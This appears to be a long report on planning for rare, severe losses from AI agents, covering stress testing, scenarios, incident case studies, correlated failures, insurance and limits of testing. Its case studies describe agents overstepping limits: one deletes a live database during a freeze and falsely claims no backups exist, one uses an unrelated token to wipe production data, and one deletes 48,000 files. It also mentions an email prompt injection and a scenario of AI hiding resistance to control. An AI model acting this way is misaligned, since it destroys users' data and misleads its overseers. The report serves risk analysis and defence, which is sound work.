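A common remedy is to invite outsiders who disagree with the organisation's assumptions. Goodwin and Wright recommend this but admit that nobody knows whether it would have led the bank to consider the sub-prime crisis. They also suggest a devil's advocate. In one experiment, groups that used this method rated their recommendations more highly than groups that sought consensus. However, the participants were rating their own work, and other research found that people who really disagree prompt a wider search for information than people playing devil's advocate.

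There is even less evidence on whether companies that use scenarios perform better. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of this, and it had replies from 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies, too few for even tentative conclusions.

Official reviewers are more enthusiastic about using several scenarios. The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted a wider range of them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which examined how the US government assesses nuclear risks, concluded that relying on a worst-case or most-likely scenario limits the options decision-makers consider, and that a wider set improves the chances of spotting rare disasters beforehand. This is sensible, but it is a committee's judgement and not the result of a test.

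Any set of scenarios may miss the event that happens, so Goodwin and Wright also discuss protection that doesn't depend on foreseeing it, such as insurance, spare capacity and investments that a company can scale back. Keeping less money in the invoice agent's account is another example.

### The British government's five AI scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to let departments test their policies against the same five scenarios. The scenarios leave out any new action by the government, so that a department can add its own policy and ask what would change.

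| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Systems are generally safe, but serious misuse continues |
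| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Leading systems resist human control and hide it |

The method comes from an earlier set of scenarios that the office created in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and voted for the five that were most varied and informative. The 2026 edition rewrites the scenarios and treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

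The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is. That is reasonable for testing policies, but without those estimates deployers can't use the set to choose an insurance limit. The scenarios are also too broad to serve as worst cases for a particular agent, though they do help deployers choose the assumptions behind those cases. Even in Slow Burn, for example, attackers can hijack agents, and agents sometimes delete documents unexpectedly.

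Planners worry that readers will treat the middle scenario of a set as the forecast, which is one reason many prefer an even number. The obvious middle of this set is Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and AI is mostly secure. The office states that the scenarios are not predictions, but readers may still treat them that way, as they did with the figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths despite a similar disclaimer from British officials. The health department guarded against this better when it adapted the set, by dropping the two slow scenarios, assuming that AI would be highly capable, and extending the other three scenarios into more extreme versions.

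Two of the five scenarios, the slow ones, may already be out of date. Both assume that AI in 2030 still can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, but OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem three months after the scenarios came out. Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI because AI can check its answers, but the assumption still looks too cautious, much like the forecasts of AI progress that Todd scored.

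The office also recommends an exercise on shocks to look for events outside the set. Departments ask what would follow if a policy they rely on failed, if a trend they expect to continue stopped, or if something they don't expect happened. A deployer could start with the safeguard it relies on most, which for the invoice agent is the cap.

### A severe test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

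Banks also test themselves against scenarios, but they calculate the loss from each one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) describes a stress test as an evaluation of a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible" scenario. The committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, found that before the 2008 financial crisis "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than three months' earnings. Risk managers had trouble getting tougher scenarios accepted because boards and senior managers often considered them implausible. Requiring scenarios to be plausible in effect let the people who would have had to act on the results reject the tougher ones.

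American regulators had a test that bank boards couldn't weaken, and it also failed. It required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages in 2008, to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions. Their regulator, OFHEO, spent almost a decade designing the test and brought it into force in 2002. Three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

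In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which accounted for most of the losses. The scenario was too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in one region of the southern United States from 1984 to 1993, where they fell 11% from peak to trough. National prices fell 18% in the crisis. Prices in the scenario also rose for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are at increasing risk of default.

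The model that estimated losses from house prices was also out of date. OFHEO had fitted it to mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had changed their standards a great deal. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the rate the model predicted. More scenarios wouldn't have corrected this, since the same model would have underestimated defaults in all of them.

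Frame and colleagues calculated that an updated model with a few more variables, such as credit scores, would have revealed a shortage of capital a year before the collapse. If OFHEO had also used the true fall in house prices, the shortage would have appeared at the end of 2006. That date shows how much the scenario mattered, but OFHEO couldn't have been expected to find the shortage then, because nobody knew how far prices would fall. It is fairer to criticize OFHEO for not updating the model, although it had an excuse for that too, because the law required it to publish the whole model and any change meant a cumbersome legal process.

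Another assumption was that the companies would take on no new business. The test covered only mortgages already on their books, but loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

Frame and colleagues don't think a test was necessarily badly designed just because its scenario was milder than what happened, since making failure impossible could cost more than it saves. That is a fair defence of OFHEO's 11% scenario, but not of using a model that nobody updated.

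### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from an outcome, usually the failure of the business, and works backwards to find what could cause it. An ordinary stress test starts from a scenario and estimates how large the loss would be, so the people running it can get a reassuring result by choosing a mild scenario.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, added the requirement after the crisis, and it took effect for banks and insurers in December 2010. Paul Sharma, an FSA director, said firms had to "identify what could cause their business to fail", according to MPA's *FSA strengthens stress testing*. The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) sets out how to do this.

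The firm first decides what counts as failure. A bank, for example, can fail before its money runs out if others lose confidence and refuse to deal with it. Next, the firm collects a wide range of events and combinations of events that could cause failure within three to five years, including sudden shocks and slow declines. It assumes that managers respond with the measures they have now, and keeps the scenarios in which the business fails anyway. It then narrows these down to the most relevant and likely ones, which it can rank without giving probabilities. Finally, it looks for ways to strengthen the business so that it would survive the same events. The board or senior managers sign off the whole exercise.

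The FSA did not use the results directly to set how much capital a firm must hold. A firm that expects to have to hold more capital for every weakness it reports has a good reason to report few. A company will have the same problem if its risk committee cuts the budget of any team that admits to a serious flaw in its agent.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent would fail if its suppliers stopped delivering for a month. Working backwards from that, staff might think of a thief emptying the account, the bank freezing it after a false fraud alert, or an update that sends every payment to an old account number while the agent reports success. Only the first involves theft, and none requires a payment above the cap. The manager's $20,000 invoice wouldn't be on the list, because it wouldn't cause the company to fail.

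Reverse tests still require firms to judge what is plausible. The FSA asked for "adverse but plausible" events and suggested, but didn't require, that firms document the scenarios they dismissed as too unlikely. A firm that doesn't do this has an incomplete record of what it considered. Goodwin and Wright use a stricter definition of plausibility in a similar method, in which planners make the best and worst results for each objective more extreme and then look for causes. They count an outcome as plausible if somebody can spell out the events that would produce it, so a manager has less room to reject a scenario because it is unwelcome.

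In 2026 the European Central Bank ran a large reverse stress test, in which it told banks to design geopolitical scenarios that would reduce their main capital ratio by three percentage points. A bank whose ratio falls from 16% to 13% has lost a lot of capital but hasn't failed, so the banks were working backwards from a fixed loss rather than from failure. The scenarios also had to be "severe but plausible", according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026).

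Each of the 110 banks could choose its own route to the loss. They often chose military conflicts or disruption to energy and supply chains, according to the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL. These may well be the greatest dangers, but they were also prominent in the news, so working backwards doesn't stop people from choosing the causes they recall most easily. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, reports in *ECB publishes 2026 Stress Test on Geopolitical Risks results* that the banks' scenarios were generally meaningful but that the ECB saw room for improvement in how some banks run their tests.

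### Simulating winters that never happened

Scientists can simulate extreme events, instead of having to imagine them, when they understand a system well enough to model it. In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any January for over a century. Nothing in the records had suggested that so much rain was possible, and the clean-up in the Thames valley cost more than £1 billion.

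Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, used the Met Office's climate prediction model to find out whether anyone could have expected such rainfall. They took simulations that started from real weather observations in each of 35 years, with 40 runs from every starting date. This gave them 22,400 simulated months between October and March, compared with 210 real ones.

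Simulated extremes are useful only if the model behaves like the real climate. To check this for each of several sets of months, the researchers drew 1,000 series from the simulations, each as long as the real record, and compared their average, spread, skew and tail weight with those of the real rainfall. In south-east England, all four real values fell within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

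Several simulated Januaries were wetter than January 2014. The researchers put the chance of a record monthly rainfall total in south-east England at 7% each winter, which comes to about 52% over ten years if the winters are independent. The chance that at least one of four English regions would break a record was 34% each winter. Some of the simulated extremes came from wind patterns that forecasters don't normally associate with wet winters, so the simulations also produced kinds of event that a workshop might have missed.

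The extra data greatly reduced the uncertainty. Samples as short as the real record were compatible with a 1% yearly chance of a month with at least 234 millimetres of rain, whereas the estimate from the full set was 0.05%. Adding data in this way directly addresses the shortage of large losses that makes a tail index hard to estimate. The Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall* adds that the government used the method in a national review of flood resilience.

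Thompson and colleagues used only one model, and they warn that this may make the results overconfident. They also assumed the climate was stable over the period, and they couldn't estimate chances below about 0.1% by counting simulated months. Even so, simulation gives a probability for an event nobody has seen, which neither a set of stories nor a reverse stress test can do.

A company can run an agent thousands of times in a copy of its payment system, but the copy contains only the attacks and faults that its builders thought to include. Rainfall simulations are less limited because the weather model contains the physics that produces storms and can be checked against decades of records.

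### Choosing a plan that holds up in many futures

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, is for cases where nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts begin with several plans and simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for a plan that performs acceptably in nearly all of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. They then identify the conditions that make that plan fail, revise it and test it again.

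A common measure is regret, the amount by which a plan costs more than the best plan for the future that occurs. The table applies it to four plans for the invoice agent, with made-up costs. Having a person approve every payment costs $80,000 a year. Keeping only $100,000 in the account and having someone check the payments before each refill costs $20,000. In the last plan, the bank also refuses to transfer more than $700,000 a day into the account, a limit slightly above the usual $600,000.

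| What happens in the year | Leave the agent as it is | Approve every payment | Small account | Small account and bank limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| One false $20,000 invoice | $20,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| An attacker controls the agent for a day | $2,000,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| The same, and the person checking approves everything | $2,000,000 | $2,080,000 | $2,020,000 | $820,000 |
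| Largest regret | $1,920,000 | $1,260,000 | $1,200,000 | $40,000 |

The small account seems like a good plan only while the person checking pays attention. If they stop, the attacker can empty one refill after another. Adding the bank limit fixes most of this problem. The combined plan isn't the cheapest in any of the first three futures, but it never costs over $40,000 more than the best alternative, and the company can see that without estimating any probabilities.

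Ignoring probabilities can waste money. In the invoice agent's loss table, the expected loss is $19,000 a year, which is less than the $20,000 that the checks cost before any losses. A company that trusted the table and could survive losing $5 million would leave the agent as it is. But more than half of that $19,000 comes from an outcome whose 0.2% probability is a guess. If the true probability were 0.4%, adding the checks would cost about the same on average as leaving the agent as it is, so the checks are cheap protection against a bad guess.

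The Government Office for Science recommends a version of this that needs no computer. Departments test a policy against all five scenarios and look for actions that help in more than one. A deployer could check an AI system's reasoning to some extent in the Transformation Economy scenario, but not in Take-Off, where the leading system's reasoning is too opaque to verify. The effectiveness of a limit that the bank enforces depends much less on which scenario comes true.

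Regret also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added a future in which an attacker alters a supplier's contract, all four plans could show the same large loss, because the plans control payments but not what the agent can sign.

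## How large losses from AI agents arise

A company deciding which scenarios to plan for can start with what agents have already done. The most detailed accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe agents deleting data. In each case, the agent's original mistake was fairly ordinary, and the size of the loss depended on what the agent could access and whether anyone could restore the data.

### Replit and the shared database

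In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-language instructions. If asked for the worst case, he would probably have described broken code and a few lost days. He had declared a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems.

Replit's AI agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent's user, Jason Lemkin, had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but nothing in Replit's system enforced a freeze.

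The mistake reached real data because Replit used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. He got the records back because a backup existed, although the agent had told him that there were none and that recovery was impossible. SaaStr reports that these false claims nearly prevented the recovery.

Even in this well-known case, the size of the loss is unclear. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demo, though the data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. According to SaaStr, he had spent 100 hours building before the deletion, so some of that work may have survived. Replit has since separated test databases from live ones.

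### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, would probably have named a broken staging environment as the worst case.

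The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held both the live database and its backups, with a single command. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds.

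Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted, so every one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this token had access to the whole account, but Crane could have chosen one limited to a single workspace or project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

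Crane and Railway agree that the token could do far more than manage domains. Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but the ones Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where the holder can act, and Crane also wanted limits on what the holder can do there. A token for managing the live system's domains might still have let its holder delete that system's database.

The accounts of the damage differ because Crane published his about 30 hours after the deletion, when his newest usable backup was three months old. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full,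 by 27 April. PocketOS therefore suffered a few days of disruption rather than losing three months of records. Crane couldn't have counted on that, since for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site but doesn't say whether the company used them here.

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explained this to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's did. Any faulty script could have caused the same loss. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made either way.

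A reverse stress test could have exposed this risk without anyone predicting what the agent would do. Crane's team would have started from the outcome "our customers can't see their bookings on a Saturday" and had to ask who and what could delete the database, and where the backups were.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. The obvious worst case was a broken mirror, which the developer could have recreated.

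*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how Claude deleted 48,000 files. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. Its script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there.

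The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the mirror. The other 48,218 were live files. The script also damaged the local history that the developer could have used to restore them, and the developer had no other up-to-date copy. The agent reported the mistake, but only after the script had finished.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent completed most of its other tasks in the project successfully. The developer therefore had some reason to trust it and would not have found the danger in a log of those earlier tasks. The whole account comes from one person's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of files.

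### The television series that an agent probably didn't delete

Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted a fully edited season of a Swedish reality show, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 14 October 2026). The production company had supposedly given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and found that no AI was involved. TV4 isn't neutral, but a named official stands behind its version, while the original sources remain anonymous.

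The case probably doesn't belong in a count of agent failures, though anyone who had read only what was published by 14 October would have included it. It is still a useful comparison for deployers because a surviving copy limited the damage, as it did for Lemkin. The editors had kept the raw footage and could cut the series again, so the show was delayed into 2027 rather than lost.

### What decided the size of the losses

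For many accidents, the loss is roughly the damage per minute, times the minutes until the damage stops, times the share that nobody can recover. The agent's access caps the total.

In all three agent cases, the reachable loss was much higher than the task required. Lemkin's agent needed only a test database, Crane's needed only the staging environment, and the developer's needed only one folder. Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents written rules against what happened. Such a rule may make a harmful action less likely, but the agent can still take it, so the reachable loss stays the same. Deployers can reduce that loss by giving the agent a token that can't delete anything.

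Speed matters because an agent can do serious damage before a person can respond. The script on the Windows computer deleted more than 500 files a second, so an alert would have reached the developer after most of the damage was done. The invoice agent normally makes 100 payments a day, and at that rate it would take two and a half days to make 250 payments at the cap. But that rate only reflects its usual workload. If nothing enforces it and the agent can make one payment a second, it can pay out the full $5 million in a little over four minutes.

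When an action is too fast to interrupt, a deployer can still make it reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deletions. The company using the invoice agent could hold every payment to a new bank account for a day. Some suppliers would get their money a day late, and someone would have to check the held payments, or the loss would still happen when the hold ended.

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete or change it. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the same volume as the database, so one command deleted both. Similarly, if the invoice agent can edit the list of suppliers' bank details and every copy of it, the company may have to call each supplier to find out which account numbers are genuine.

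None of these incidents involved an attacker. Cyera, the security vendor behind *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, advertises 188 cases of agents causing damage without one. That figure is worth following up but doesn't measure how common such cases are, particularly as Cyera sells products that address the problem.

Attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and reported that no customers had been affected. The invoice agent reads documents from outsiders, so anyone who can send the company an invoice can attempt a similar attack.

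Deployers should also estimate the size of losses from attacks and accidents differently. An attacker looks for the most valuable thing within reach and keeps going, so the reachable loss is a fairly realistic estimate for a successful attack. It is a pessimistic estimate for an accident, which ends when the faulty command does and may cause much less damage.

### One fault in many agents

The losses described so far each involve one agent. A company with a dozen agents may run them all on the same model, connect them to the same payment tool and update them on the same night. A fault in the model, the tool or the update can then affect all twelve.

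Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures has a cause that makes every component fail at once. Suppose each of twelve agents has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $1 million. The table compares independent failures with the case where a tenth of each agent's failures are shared by all twelve.

| | All failures independent | One-tenth shared |
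|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Chance that all twelve fail | 1 in a trillion trillion | about 1 in 1,000 |

When some failures are shared, the chance of losing $12 million rises from practically zero to 1 in 1,000. A committee would miss this if it looked only at the expected loss, which is the same in both columns, and the chance of a year without any failure, which is slightly higher with shared failures. A separate worst case for each agent would also leave out a loss of that size, because it would stop at $1 million.

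The one-tenth is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real share for AI agents. A well-known example of a shared fault in ordinary software occurred in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

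The model behind an agent can change without the deployer noticing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that one of Anthropic's safety systems had automatically switched the developer to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that this may have contributed, though the link is unproven. If an AI provider can change the model during a task, the deployer's tests of the old model may not apply to the new one.

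The agents in the three deletion cases all appear to have run on Anthropic's models. This is very weak evidence that those models are riskier, because they are popular for coding and so will be involved in many coding accidents. But it does suggest how a fault in one developer's model could affect many deployers.

Using different models for different agents would remove some of this dependence, but agents that all rely on one payment tool would still share that risk. A deployer can start by listing each agent's model, tools, credentials and update schedule, then asking what would happen if any item that appears more than once went wrong. For PocketOS, one such item would have been the volume that held both the database and its backups.

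### Agents that check each other

Some companies have agents work in teams, often with one agent checking another. Checking would be a powerful safeguard if the two agents failed independently. If each failed 1% of the time, both would fail together only once in 10,000 tries on average.

The two agents are unlikely to fail independently. If both run on the same model, whatever leads one to accept a false invoice may well lead the other to accept it too. Both would also read any instruction hidden in the invoice. If even a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times what it would be if their failures were independent.

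The owner of the invoice agent therefore shouldn't multiply the two 1% chances just because a second agent approves the payments. A spending limit at the bank is a better second safeguard, because it doesn't depend on an agent noticing anything.

Agents can also cause a loss together even when none of them has failed. If several departments' agents draw on the same bank account, their payments could each make sense for the department concerned but together leave too little for wages. Giving each agent its own budget would prevent this.

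### What incident databases can and can't show

To find out whether losses from AI agents have a heavy tail, a deployer would ideally look up a few hundred of them with their costs. Public databases collect incidents, but mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database, for example, built its entry on Replit from five reports. Such databases are good for learning what kinds of failure have happened, so they can help a deployer fill in missing rows on a risk form.

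We can't tell from these incidents how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Costs are usually missing too. None of the three deletions by agents has a published loss in dollars, and losing "48,218 files" could ruin a business or set it back by a weekend's work.

Early reports can also be wrong about the outcome. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records the deletion of all backups and significant data loss. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Anyone using that summary to count permanent losses would wrongly include this incident.

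The most serious problem is selection bias. Crane, Lemkin and the developer with the missing files all made their own cases public, but a company that loses $300,000 to an agent that overpays has little reason to do the same.

Selective reporting can make the tail of the loss distribution look heavier or lighter than it is. Suppose losses follow a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.5, and the chance of a report grows with the square root of the loss, so that a loss 100 times as large is 10 times as likely to be reported. The reported losses then have a tail index of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which implies an infinite average loss, although the true average is only three times the smallest loss. If companies are better at hiding their largest losses, the tail looks too light instead. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI agents.

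### Cyber losses as a comparison

Data on losses from AI agents is scarce, and the closest substitute is the record of cyber incidents and data breaches. These also involve software, stolen or excessive access, and damage that spreads faster than people respond. They are better documented, partly because American states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost. A company has no similar general duty when its agent deletes the company's own files.

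In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied how many people's identities were exposed in each breach. They estimated a tail index of 0.7, with an uncertainty of about 0.1, which means the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no stable average. The index was the same for different types and sizes of organisation.

In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) instead found that breach sizes followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Its tail is eventually lighter than a Pareto tail, but the two can be hard to tell apart in the range the data covers. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade. A heavy tail produces an occasional enormous breach even when the distribution isn't changing, and people can mistake that for a trend.

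Both studies counted records, but a deployer needs to know losses in dollars. If costs grew only with the square root of the number of records, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for costs. That tail would be much less alarming, though still heavy.

*Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) found that data breaches had a median cost of about $170,000 but an average of nearly $6 million, some 35 times as much. If the costs are log-normal with that median and average, the worst 1 in 100 breaches account for about 63% of the total. The share was 66% in the earlier example of a Pareto law with no ceiling and a tail index of 1.1. So even under a log-normal distribution, which has a lighter tail, a company that named its 1-in-100 breach as the worst case would leave out most of the expected cost.

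Losses from AI agents could plausibly be heavy-tailed. A loss that is the product of several varying factors, such as how fast the agent acts, the time to detection and the share of the loss that can't be recovered, tends toward a log-normal distribution, because multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. This holds only if the factors are fairly independent, which they may not be. Differences in access could make the tail even heavier, since some agents can reach one folder and others can reach a company's entire database.

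Other differences could make agent losses milder than breach losses. Many breaches involve a criminal who wants to do harm, and nobody can recall leaked data, whereas both Replit's and Railway's customers got their records back. For now a deployer should probably assume a heavy tail up to the reachable loss, although the cyber figures support this only by analogy, and treat any exact tail index for agents as a guess.

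### How insurers treat a fault that hits many clients

An insurer can cope with large losses if they don't all arrive together. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $13 million. If a tenth of each client's risk comes from a single fault they all share, the average is still about $10 million, but in one year out of 1,000 all 10,000 clients claim at once and the insurer owes $1 billion.

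Cyber insurers have responded by treating widespread events separately. In the early 2020s Chubb introduced policies that can set a different limit and deductible for an event that affects many clients than for an incident confined to one. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, including attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

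Insurers have started to apply the same reasoning to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. Some insurers, however, sell policies specifically for losses from faulty AI.

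The company with the invoice agent could therefore buy a $5 million policy and still not be fully covered for some losses of that size. If a thief steals the company's credentials, the full limit may apply. If a faully model update makes thousands of companies' agents pay the wrong accounts on the same day, a lower limit or an exclusion may apply. The buyer should ask the broker about each case separately, because the payout depends on the cause of the loss as well as its size.

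## Estimating rare agent failures from tests

Public records don't show how often agents fail, so a deployer may try to measure the rate by testing the agent before launch. Even if the invoice agent processes 1,000 test invoices without making a false payment, it could still fail quite often.

### What a clean test shows

If the agent makes a false payment on a share *p* of invoices and the runs are independent, the chance of 1,000 runs without a false payment is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.003 and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 3 in 1,000 the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs. After *n* clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

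The invoice agent makes 24,000 payments a year, so the test still can't rule out about 72 false payments a year. At the cap, those would cost $1.44 million. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 runs can't show that. To bring the limit down to one false payment a year, the company would need 72,000 clean runs, or three for every payment the agent makes in a year. The rule is more practical for modest claims. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses it to plan a few hundred runs per condition, enough to show that the chance of damage is below 1%.

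Published results often leave out the number of runs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports one kind of misbehaviour in 0.0% of samples. They comment that "zero is not a rate". The observed rate may not have been zero either, since 0.04% also rounds to 0.0%. At 0.04%, the invoice agent would fail about ten times a year.

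The runs also have to be different enough to count separately. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one of OpenAI's reported results came from repeating a single task, so the attempts can't simply count as independent trials. If the company had its agent process the same invoice 1,000 times, it would learn little about how the agent handles other invoices.

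Some failure rates are too low to detect reliably with any practical number of tests. An agent that fails once in 10,000 payments has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 99% chance. The company could hardly tell the two agents apart from such a test, although the first would make two or three false payments a year and the second about one every four years. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

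### Failures that take several steps

Many of the worst things an agent could do require several steps. To steal from the company through the invoice agent, an attacker might have to get a false invoice accepted, add a new bank account, get past the cap and release the money. Testers can start the agent at each step and see whether it carries that step out. Researchers tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models this way in 2024, with ten runs at each step. On one task with four steps, all forty unguided runs failed.

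*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates from forty clean runs how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing all four steps might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the limit is only 10.

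The difference arises because an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. So a deployer should check what a failed attempt leaves behind. If the new bank account stays on the supplier list after the payment fails, the attacker has one fewer step next time. If the account is removed after every refused payment, the attacker has to repeat that step, and the same test results give much stronger assurance.

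These figures assume that no step is ever easier in live use than in the test, whatever has happened before. A shared cause breaks that assumption, just as it weakens the protection from having one agent check another. If 1 attacker in 100 knows a trick that gets through every step, the chance of passing two steps is 1 in 100, but multiplying the separate test results would give 1 in 10,000. The forty runs can't rule out a shared cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence that testing step by step can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

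### Forecasting from small probabilities

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses that information to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

Researchers start with a set of test queries, or requests to the model. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and comply once. The chance that a query produces the bad behaviour is its elicitation probability. The researchers estimate this probability for every test query and rank the results. The highest-ranked queries matter most because they usually account for much of the risk.

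Next, they convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast a deployment of 100,000 queries, they use the line to find the score that 1 query in 100,000 should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

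A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. The table shows a made-up case in which the factor is two-thirds.

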